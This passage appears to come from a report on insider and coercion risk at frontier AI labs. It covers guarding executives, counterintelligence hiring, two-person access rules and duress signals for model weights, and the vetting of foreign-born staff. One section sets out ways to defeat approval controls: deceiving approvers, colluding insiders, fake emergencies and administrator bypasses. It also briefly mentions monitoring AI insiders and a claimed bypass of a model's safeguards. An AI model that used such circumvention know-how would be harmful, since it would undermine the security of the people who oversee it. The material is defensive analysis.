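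These sums reflect how worried the boards are, but whether the protection works is difficult to measure because a deterred attacker leaves no record. A guard was at Altman's house during the April attack, which burned only an outside gate, but it isn't clear that the guard's presence limited the damage.

Bodyguards also address only physical threats. Nvidia spent $4 million on security for Jensen Huang in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, covering his homes, travel, drivers and monitoring. None of that would stop someone from exploiting a relationship he chose to enter.

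Security teams try to spot dangerous people before they arrive. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," and the newspaper reported that the company was already tracking several of the people it later reported to the police. This is some evidence that the process picks out the right people, but judging it would also require knowing how many others Anthropic tracks who never do anything.

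The journalist Daniel Boguslaw objects that the same team watches activists. His October 2026 article in the *Prospect* quotes an Anthropic manager who described getting an hour's warning that organizers had moved up a protest, which let the company bring an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. An Anthropic job posting lists "activism" among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. Rerouting a car around a protest harms nobody, but keeping files on people because they oppose AI could. A company can reduce that risk by opening a file only after a threat or an attempt to reach someone.

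Boguslaw also reports that the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices had authorized a strike over pay. Their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Guards are insiders whom a company's program should cover, because they can let people into buildings and a bribe too small to tempt an engineer could equal a year of their wages.

### Help for families

Anthropic's board extended its protection to the Amodeis' families. Ordinary employees' families can be targets too, and in April a man allegedly threatened employees' children online. There is little evidence about which measures protect families, so most are inferred from kidnapping and fraud cases.

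A phone number that relatives can call at any hour is cheap and probably the most useful measure. A husband may be the first to notice an unfamiliar car outside the house but not know whom to ask for at his wife's company. Families can also agree on a private word to verify a caller's identity, since software can now imitate voices. When a threat is already under way, the company can pay for a hotel, a lawyer or a guard. It should offer these to an engineer as readily as to an executive, because an adversary may be more interested in the engineer.

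### The counterintelligence hires

AI companies increasingly hire former spies and investigators to run these programs. Ma reported in Fortune that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Reuters compiled the figures from data by Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking company. They are outside estimates that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed.

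The trend is probably real, but the totals depend on which jobs count as counterintelligence. For example, Anthropic has been advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer to track sophisticated adversaries. Someone in that job might work only on hackers and never talk to an employee about a suspicious friend. The totals also leave out departures. OpenAI has confirmed that it dismissed some members of a team that protected its proprietary data, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

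OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff, according to a Financial Times report cited by Constantin. The report relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic's advisers include a former CIA deputy director, and OpenAI's board includes a former head of the National Security Agency.

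Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit people, because many of them used to do it. They have also spent their careers in agencies that can legitimately investigate their employees' private lives.

### When the helpers are also the investigators

Most other parts of the program depend on an internal reporting line, which is also the easiest part to undermine. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says reporting should be easy and routine, and companies should handle concerns "sensitively and without apportioning blame." In 2025 Anthropic announced a program to give staff incentives to report risks, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. Incentives may encourage staff to report an approach by a stranger at a conference, but they could also encourage people to report each other, which would make someone with a secret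 more cautious about using the reporting line.

A helper often needs the same facts that an investigator looks for. The same official guidance lists debt, drug or alcohol abuse and conflicts at work as possible signs of an insider who might harm the company. It sensibly recommends responding with help, but a blackmailed employee with gambling debts can't be sure whether the company will help or investigate her. If reports go to the "internal risk" team, she may decide to deal with the blackmailer alone.

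Aviation provides a working example of separating support from discipline. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many of which pilots would presumably have kept to themselves if they could only report to the regulator.

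Investigators have a strong argument against keeping counseling separate from investigations. An anonymous report about a runway is still useful a month later, but a blackmailed engineer may have a working password, so somebody has to switch off her access quickly, find out what she has handed over and check whether the blackmailer has contacted her colleagues. A counselor who kept her secret while the model weights were stolen would not help her or anyone else. Separation could also protect a thief who invents a threat once he is caught. Some insiders never report anything and have to be found by other means, as when Google caught Linwei Ding by searching his network activity.

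Each side is partly right, and a company can address most of both sides' concerns by limiting what the support officer shares with investigators. Investigators need to know what the blackmailer demanded, what the engineer can access, what she gave him and how he contacts her. They seldom need to read the messages about her affair. The support officer could pass on what investigators need within the hour and keep the rest private, as long as the officer explains this arrangement to the engineer before she starts talking. Somebody outside the investigation should then decide on any discipline, under a written rule that protects people who report promptly, but not from discipline for theft that began before the threat.

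The company should be open about the limits of this arrangement. Its lawyers represent the company, which can give prosecutors whatever an employee tells them, so it should pay for her to have her own lawyer. It can't promise that the police won't charge her. It also can't ignore every secret she reveals, such as an affair with a subordinate, though an affair with a neighbor is none of its business.

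Executives can overrule the people who protect them, because those people work for them. "Security teams don't have a veto," the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. O'Neill says that by the time a security professional raises concerns, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen, and he recommends giving others a way to intervene. At a company where the head of security reports to the chief executive, that means letting a bodyguard or an assistant contact an independent board member without the chief executive's permission.

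## Access rules that make coercing one person insufficient

Access rules prevent a blackmailed engineer from copying or altering an important model alone. They work even if she stays silent, whereas a company's support officer can help only if she asks. The rules may also make her safer, since an adversary gains little by threatening someone who can't deliver what he wants.

Access rules, like a bank's time-delay locks, deter an adversary only if he knows about them. A kidnapper who thinks his hostage can download the model weights may not believe her when she says she needs a colleague's approval. A company could therefore announce that no employee can download the weights alone.

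### Fewer people, for less time

An adversary could threaten any employee who has access to the weights, so a company should give access to few people. RAND's SL3, the lowest of its security levels meant to withstand insiders, sets a limit for each kind of access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies.

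The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these limits. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unjustified or impossible.

The restriction on outgoing data matters as much as the number of people. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a coerced researcher would need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model. A compressed copy can work nearly as well, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the file. Stealing a tenth would take about eight years, which is still far too long for a blackmailer.

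Companies can also limit how long access lasts. Anyone who threatens an engineer with standing access can make her open a system at any hour. In 2023 Anthropic described an alternative in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and loses it after a set time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend similar temporary permissions for systems that hold algorithmic insights, with a record of everything the employee does.

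US prosecutors accuse Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter engineer, of spying for Saudi Arabia and using his standing access to look up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, although his job didn't require it. He left the country before they charged him, so no court has tested the allegations. He is accused of helping willingly, but a coerced engineer with the same access could have done the same damage. If Twitter had required a reason and a colleague's consent for each search, an engineer would have had to justify thousands of searches to colleagues.

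### A second person's approval

Under multi-party authorization, a coerced engineer can still make a request, but she can't carry it out alone. A well-designed system works in four steps:

1. The engineer states what she wants to do, why, and for how long.
2. The system sends the request to an approver, who sees the exact action and not just her description of it.
3. The approver accepts or refuses from a different device, using their own security key.
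4. The system performs only the approved action and keeps a record that neither of them can edit.

The approver should be a human. A coerced engineer may control the AI agents that work under her account, so an agent's approval would add little protection.

A company can also build the rule into the encryption that protects the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend threshold cryptography, which divides a secret key among several holders so that no one has all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the simplest way to divide a key in 1979. It relies on two points determining a straight line. The key is a number, and the company chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single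 point can cross the axis anywhere. Threshold cryptography goes further by letting the holders use the key together without assembling it in one place.

An administrator might be able to switch off an approval rule in software, but when a key is split among several people, none of them can decrypt anything alone, whatever the settings. A split key mainly protects stored copies of the weights, though, because the weights are still exposed while a computer is using them.

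### RAND's recommendations at each level

RAND's two studies recommend the following access rules. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Model weights (RAND) | Algorithmic insights (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the system logs it | No separate compartments |
| 2 | Weights stay on servers, and staff need a hardware key to reach them; the whole development team may still have access | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
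| 3 | Limits of 100, 50 and 20 people; no standing access; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Temporary access tied to a task; formal compartments; divided keys |
| 4 | At least 24 hours to review changes to the code that controls access to the weights; neither one person nor a pair can physically reach them without further approval | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; separate encryption for each compartment |
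| 5 | Nobody works with the system alone | Staff in the most secret compartments work in only one; two people handle transfers between compartments |

At SL3, RAND also requires several people to approve any full copy of the weights. One of them must be a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer.

### Delays and silent alarms

The 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other employees time to see a proposed change and block it. RAND had in mind an attacker who takes over several employees' devices and approves his own change overnight. The wait would also hinder a kidnapper, who would have to hold an engineer's family for more than a day while her colleagues expected to hear from her. It is less effective against a blackmailer, who can wait, and it only works if someone reads the proposed changes.

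Delays also make it easier to use a duress signal, which lets someone under threat raise an alarm while appearing to obey. Some burglar alarms have a second code that seems to switch the alarm off but silently alerts the monitoring company. An AI company could give each key employee a second PIN for her security key. If she used it, the system would appear to accept her request but would alert the security team and hold the request for review. If every request normally waits a day, the person threatening her would see nothing unusual.

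An attacker may know that duress codes exist. *Panic Passwords* (Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner, 2008) shows that a system with one normal password and one panic password fails against an attacker who can make the victim log in repeatedly. The attacker demands a different password each time, so one of the first two must be the real one. The paper proposes systems with many panic passwords, which the victim can keep supplying. A delay that applies even to the normal password also helps, because the attacker can't quickly find out which one worked.

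False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Many US cities ban burglar alarms whose duress code is the normal code with one added to the last digit, because people type it by mistake and summon the police. A company that receives several false alarms a month may stop treating alarms as urgent.

When the engineer raises a real alarm, the security team should be ready to quietly freeze her access and contact the police through an arrangement made in advance. Phoning her to ask whether she is safe could alert the person beside her that she raised an alarm. She has to trust the team to respond quietly before she will use the signal, especially if someone is holding her family.

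RAND's benchmarks don't include duress signals, and no leading AI company has publicly said that it uses them. A company might have good reason to keep them secret, so this silence is weak evidence that no company uses them. The argument for using duress signals at AI companies is based on their use in banks and alarm systems.

### Separated work areas

Secrets can leak in the office even if a digital approval system protects them. A coerced employee from another team might read a whiteboard or listen to a conversation over lunch.

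OpenAI uses "tented spaces" and turnstiles to close off parts of its offices, and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, takes these details from the Financial Times report on the companies' intelligence hires.

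"Tented" refers to who may know about a project as well as where people sit. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff developing the o1 model had to check that a colleague was also part of the project, or "tent," before discussing it in shared office space.

Separation makes most of a company's employees less useful to an adversary, but it can also help him identify those with access. Anyone who watches the entrance to a restricted building can see who works there. Such surveillance is a realistic concern, since prosecutors say that Igor D'iu followed a Palantir employee as she drove from Palo Alto. A shared entrance with restricted floors inside would reveal less.

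### How much a two-person rule could reduce the risk

Suppose each person who can export a model has a 0.5% chance each year of being successfully coerced, independently of the others. This figure is invented, because no one has published a rate at which adversaries coerce AI staff.

If an adversary has probability p of coercing each of n people, each person avoids coercion with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the adversary coerces at least one of them is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.5%, this is about 22% for 50 people and about 4.9% for 10.

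If two of the 10 must act together, the adversary fails when he coerces nobody or only one person. His chance of success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is about 0.11%, or roughly one in 900.

This figure is too optimistic because the two employees' risks are linked. An adversary who has coerced one employee can ask her who approves her requests and where that person lives. He also knows that his method works and that what he has gained so far is useless without a second person. The Northern Bank gang coerced two employees through their families on the same night.

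Suppose instead that an adversary who has coerced one person succeeds with a second 30% of the time. The yearly risk is then 4.9% × 0.3, or about 1.5%.

| People with access | One can act alone | Two must act, independent risks | Two must act, 30% chance with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.11% | 1.5% |

If 50 people have access and an attacker who has coerced one of them has a 30% chance of coercing a second, the two-person rule leaves a higher risk than letting any of 10 people act alone. A company that adopts the rule therefore still needs a short access list.

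The example also assumes that each person's risk stays at 0.5% when the list gets shorter. That makes sense for an adversary who finds victims by chance, such as a criminal who comes across an engineer's secrets. But an intelligence service that has decided to coerce somebody will choose from whoever is left. If it makes the same number of attempts against 10 people as it would have made against 50, the company's total risk doesn't fall, and each of the 10 faces five times the danger. This is a strong reason to give them more personal protection. RAND recommends guards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, but only at SL5.

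### How an adversary could get around the rules

An adversary who has coerced one engineer doesn't need to coerce a second person if the engineer can deceive her approver. Colleagues trust her, and she knows which explanations sound normal. In the example with 10 people, if approvers accept half of all requests without checking them, the yearly risk is about 2.4%, even if the adversary never coerces anyone else. People who approve dozens of requests a day are likely to stop reading them. The company can reduce this problem by requiring approval less often and by occasionally sending fake requests to see whether approvers notice.

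Two insiders may also work together willingly, or stay under an adversary's control for months. Choosing the approver at random makes it harder for them to approve each other's requests. If an adversary controls two of 10 people and one of them makes a request, the system will pick the other only one time in nine. The adversary can have the insider try again, but each refused request gives someone else a reason to ask questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory vacations and job rotation at the fourth level, so that someone else regularly does each person's work and may notice misuse.

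Emergency overrides are another way around the rules. If a widely used model fails at 3 a.m., the engineer on call may need to act before an approver wakes up. A coerced engineer could claim an emergency or cause one. An override should therefore let her restart a service but not export its weights, and it should notify several people as soon as she uses it. At SL5, RAND doesn't allow exceptions to security rules even when a system is down.

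Administrators who can change the approval system may be able to bypass it. RAND warns about features that force a change through without approval and about ways to reach files directly. Changes to the approval system and additions to the list of approvers also need a second person's consent. Otherwise an adversary could coerce one administrator into creating a false second approver.

The US National Security Agency struggled to limit privileged access even after Edward Snowden, who had worked there as a system administrator, leaked a huge number of classified files in 2013. The agency announced a two-person rule for administrators and said it would cut their number sharply. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. An AI company with less experience and higher staff turnover could easily have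 the same trouble.

A company can safely announce that exporting a model takes two people, which can deter an adversary, but it should keep their names and the selection method private so that he doesn't learn whom to coerce. Keeping this private is hard inside the company because colleagues know who approves what. Anthropic removes some details of its protections from the public version of its security goals but gives the full version to all full-time employees. That helps staff understand the goals, but an adversary who coerces any one of these employees could learn the removed details.

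No approval rule can stop an engineer from repeating what she remembers. Compartments limit how much she knows, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Internal AI assistants can also undermine compartments if they can read the whole codebase and answer questions from anyone.

### What the laboratories have committed to

Anthropic has published the most specific recent commitments on insider access. In May 2025, it said it had introduced two-party authorization for access to model weights, along with limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. These were among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

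The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the threats that its security standard had to address. The exclusion covered people who could get even temporary access to systems that process the model weights. The standard therefore did not require protection against an engineer with such access who had been coerced by a foreign government, although two-party authorization might still have stopped her.

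Under security goals published in 2026, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human or AI insiders. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements, including defenses against attempts to steal weights or interfere with training. Searching the records could expose a coerced engineer's unusual actions, but possibly only after she has taken them. The records would also give the company a detailed picture of innocent employees' work.

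OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to its storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires unless someone renews it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels, recommending SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The framework does not commit the company to having those protections in place by a certain date.

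These are all the companies' own statements. They support the claim that two-person approval is becoming normal for model weights, but they don't show how often approvers refuse a request or who can override them.

### The cost to research

Strict access rules slow down the people they protect. Researchers often need to inspect a model closely to find out why it fails, and RAND acknowledges that many popular tools for this require full access to the weights. Those tools don't meet RAND's SL3 conditions, so a company would have to rebuild them, move the work to an isolated room, or give up some research.

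Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable limits on flexibility at the third level and major changes to how a company operates at the fourth and fifth. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security requires burdensome measures, but disagreed about whether the protection justifies the burden. The answer depends on the value of the secret and on who wants it.

Anthropic has tried to measure how extreme security would affect research productivity. Its *Previous goals* describes a plan for a small imitation of a research environment with isolated networks and tight physical controls. In May 2026, the company postponed the first phase from May to September to work on more immediate security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run work in them to test the effect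 on productivity, but it did not publish a result, and it had given less attention to the physical controls. It also said it would soon put some systems that run finished models in isolated environments. That should be easier than isolating research, because fewer people need to experiment with a finished model.

A company can avoid much of the disruption by reserving the strictest rules for rare actions. A second approval and a 24-hour wait are a minor nuisance for someone who exports a model once a month. They would make work nearly impossible for a researcher who changes an experiment ten times a day, and give her good reason to look for a way around them. RAND's restricted interfaces let her run and adjust the model as often as she likes without being able to copy it.

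## Vetting and clearances, and their effect on foreign-born staff

Even the strictest access rules leave some people with access, such as the engineers allowed to copy the model weights and the colleagues who approve their requests. Personnel vetting means checking these people's backgrounds, contacts and vulnerabilities before and during sensitive work. The most thorough vetting system in the United States is the security clearance, which the government designed for its own secrets and reserves for citizens. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so they can't adopt it unchanged.

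### What a clearance adds to a background check

An employer usually buys an ordinary background check from a screening company. It covers criminal records, past jobs, degrees, the right to work in the US and sometimes sanctions lists or a credit report. Most employers run it once, before the job starts. It won't reveal that an applicant's brother works for a foreign ministry or that someone is blackmailing her.

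A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. The applicant fills in a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about relatives and close contacts abroad, foreign travel and property, debts, drug use and criminal conduct. Investigators compare the answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. The government used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years, but now runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continuously. Some agencies add a lie-detector test, which federal law bars most private employers from using.

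Security clearances don't stop every spy. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes both held them while spying. The overall effect of clearances is unknown because nobody can count the would-be spies whom vetting turned away or discouraged from applying.

An AI company also can't get an employee a clearance unless the government sponsors it and the job involves classified information. Working with the company's model weights doesn't normally qualify, because they are usually private property, not classified material. A naturalized citizen born in China can hold a clearance. A noncitizen, such as a Canadian on a work visa, can at most receive a "limited access authorization," which the government grants rarely and never for Top Secret material.

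### How the guidelines treat coercion

Officials decide who gets a clearance under *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017. It has 13 guidelines, each with a list of concerns and a list of facts that can outweigh them. Officials must consider the whole person and resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. Four of the guidelines bear most directly on coercion and bribery:

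| Guideline | What an adversary could exploit | What can count in the applicant's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, property or business abroad | Little chance of having to choose between them and the US; prompt reporting of foreign contacts, requests or threats |
| Personal conduct | Something she hides because it would damage her standing | Correcting a false answer before anyone confronts her; steps to reduce the vulnerability |
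| Sexual behavior | Behavior that someone could use to blackmail her | The behavior "no longer serves as a basis for coercion, exploitation, or duress" |
| Finances | Debts she can't pay, or wealth she can't explain | A cause outside her control, such as illness; a repayment plan that she follows |

Under the guidelines, disclosure counts in an applicant's favor because a blackmailer can't threaten to reveal what people already know. The official only has to conclude that nobody can use an applicant's affair against her, not approve of it. Lying about it on the questionnaire makes matters worse, because the lie is a crime and a blackmailer can threaten to reveal that too.

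The government's treatment of gay employees shows how an employer can create the vulnerability it fears. From the 1950s, agencies dismissed gay staff or refused them clearances, partly on the grounds that spies could blackmail them. But the threat of exposure was powerful largely because gay officials would lose their jobs if exposed. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from denying access to classified information solely because of sexual orientation, which removed much of that threat.

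Officials consider which country an applicant's relatives live in, what they do there, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are, because disclosure doesn't remove a foreign government's power over those relatives. An honest applicant can therefore be denied a clearance because of where her parents live.

### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic has told investors that job applicants using false identities target the company. The extracts Constantin quotes don't show how many applied, who sent them or whether any were hired. CBS News reports that the company was concerned that these applicants could gain access to proprietary information.

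The best-documented impostors are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities and send their wages to the regime. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that it had hired one. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check found no problems because he was using a real American's identity. He had also used AI to alter the photograph he submitted. Malware began loading as soon as he received his company laptop. KnowBe4 said it contained the laptop before he got any company data.

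Such workers often need a helper in the United States to receive their laptops and keep them connected, so that the employer sees an American internet address. Christina Chapman did this from her home in Arizona as part of a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 US companies. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some North Korean workers were also extorting employers who had discovered them, by stealing source code and demanding money to keep it private.

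A background check looks up the history attached to a name but doesn't establish that the name belongs to the person on the video call. A company can catch most remote impostors by meeting new employees in person to compare their faces with their identity documents and interview recordings, and to hand them their laptops. These steps are cheap, and the company can apply them to everyone, whatever their nationality.

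A private company's background checks won't catch a foreign agent who applies under his own name with a genuine doctorate. The only evidence against him may be in an intelligence agency's files, which the company can't search.

### What the US government did in 2026

AI companies were tightening their own screening by June 2024. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* reports that the venture capital firm Sequoia was also urging some companies it had invested in to vet staff more closely, and that people worried about growing xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian ancestry.

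Some Trump administration officials later considered a much more drastic measure, barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept it out of an executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. This account comes from The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as summarized in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). No text of the proposal is public, so it isn't clear whether it would have covered green-card holders, who are foreign citizens with permanent residence.

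On June 5, Trump offered companies help instead. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. Companies can decline, and because the help only "may include" assistance with personnel vetting, agencies can comply without vetting anyone. Trump did not specify which employees the agencies would check, what standard they would use, or what would happen to someone who failed.

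The deadline was October 3. No agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership since then, though companies and intelligence agencies would both have reasons to keep one secret.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

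The order applied to staff in California because of the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The regulations don't count green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons.

According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials issued the order after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and after they had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Suspicion of spying by Anthropic's staff was not the reason. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The order is weak evidence that the government considers foreign employees dangerous, but it shows how quickly a company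 may have to cut off their access.

The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had long advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

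On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as approved organizations and their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he lifted the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which expressly covers deemed exports.

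The same thing could happen again. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

### Three ways to decide who gets access

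The narrowest proposal reserves deep vetting for a few roles. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that laboratories adapt the technology control plans that defense and semiconductor companies use to decide which employees may see controlled technology. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Employees who use unreleased models, or who test models for help with biological weapons or hacking, would also face a review of their travel, finances and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire, undergo continuous checks, and face a review based on the SEAD-4 guidelines. Noncitizens could pass because the company would make the decision.

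One reason to limit the deepest checks to a few people is that checking everyone would flag many innocent employees. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees secretly work for a foreign service, and a review identifies four of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The company would have about 254 suspects, 250 of them innocent. If it reviewed only the 100 people with access to the weights, it would wrongly flag about five, and it could look into each case properly. Any review for something as rare as spying will mostly flag innocent people, so a company should investigate further before firing anyone who is flagged.

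Arnold (2025) makes a broader proposal in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, which compares laboratories working toward the most advanced AI to private nuclear facilities. He would require federal vetting and clearances for staff who work on high-risk models, and would treat those models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He doesn't discuss employees who aren't citizens. Under today's clearance rules, his plan would force most of them out of that work because of their citizenship, unless Congress created a new kind of clearance.

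AI security specialists support vetting but have not settled on a design. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Its priorities include vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, but the experts did not rate this among the ten most important. In Congress, a bill introduced on September 29 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report their vetting policies, according to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

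The third option is to exclude people by nationality, as in the ban on foreign staff that officials floated. Others have called for closer scrutiny without publicly demanding a ban. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argued in November that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information even if nobody steals a model. "You can just find out what they're working on," she said, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

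### The case for strict vetting

The case for strict vetting starts with how much a company could lose. It can't recover stolen weights, and a single theft could hand a rival state years of work. If the most advanced models become as important to military power as many officials expect, even a small chance of theft may justify vetting that is very expensive and sometimes unfair to innocent employees. Congress has accepted this reasoning for nuclear weapons. Since April 2025, it has barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of US nuclear weapons laboratories, unless the government grants a waiver.

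Supporters of strict rules can argue for them without doubting foreign employees' loyalty. If a loyal engineer's parents live under a hostile government, that government can threaten them to coerce her. Her American-born colleague doesn't face this risk, and no employer can remove it. The company also can't rely on her to report a threat, because her silence may protect her parents.

Vetting only the people who handle weights would also leave algorithmic insights exposed. Hundreds of researchers may know a valuable training method, and any of them could explain it in conversation. This is the best argument for a system as broad as Arnold's.

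Some evidence links foreign ties to espionage. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a 2008 study for the Defense Department, Katherine Herbig found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens and to have foreign connections. The two best-known insider cases at AI companies also involve foreign citizens. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, is Chinese, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, is Saudi.

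Two cases can't establish a rate, though, particularly in an industry where so many employees are foreign-born. Investigators may also look harder at foreign staff and so catch more of them. Alfozan's case is a poor argument for a ban based on the export rules, because he holds a green card and the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him. A review of his contacts might have been more useful. A Saudi royal with whom he often communicated had tried to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. No court has tested the charge against him.

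### What exclusion would cost

In July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security. The research group MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

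These figures don't show how many people a ban would remove, because the 70% includes naturalized citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, and people who publish at conferences may differ from the staff of frontier laboratories. AI companies don't publish their employees' nationalities. Still, a ban would probably remove enough people to disrupt every leading laboratory. When Lutnick issued his order, Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that developing frontier models might become illegal, given how many foreigners work on them.

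A ban could also help China, the country it was meant to guard against. China recruits AI researchers abroad, and some of those whom American companies turned away would go there, taking their skills and much of what they had learned.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, is evidence of how broad suspicion affects researchers. MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged by late 2021, of whom 88% were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. In many cases against academics, prosecutors alleged undisclosed links to China but no spying. They dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, a year after his arrest.

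The initiative also caught real spies. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain aircraft-engine technology from GE Aviation, was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no sign that bias drove its decisions, but that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

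In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent in the last months of the China Initiative and just after it ended. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey is good evidence that heavy-handed enforcement frightens innocent people, but we can't use it to predict how many engineers would resign over vetting. The most worried academics may have been more likely to respond, those who thought about leaving may not go, and prosecution is much more frightening than a company's questionnaire.

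### What discrimination law allows

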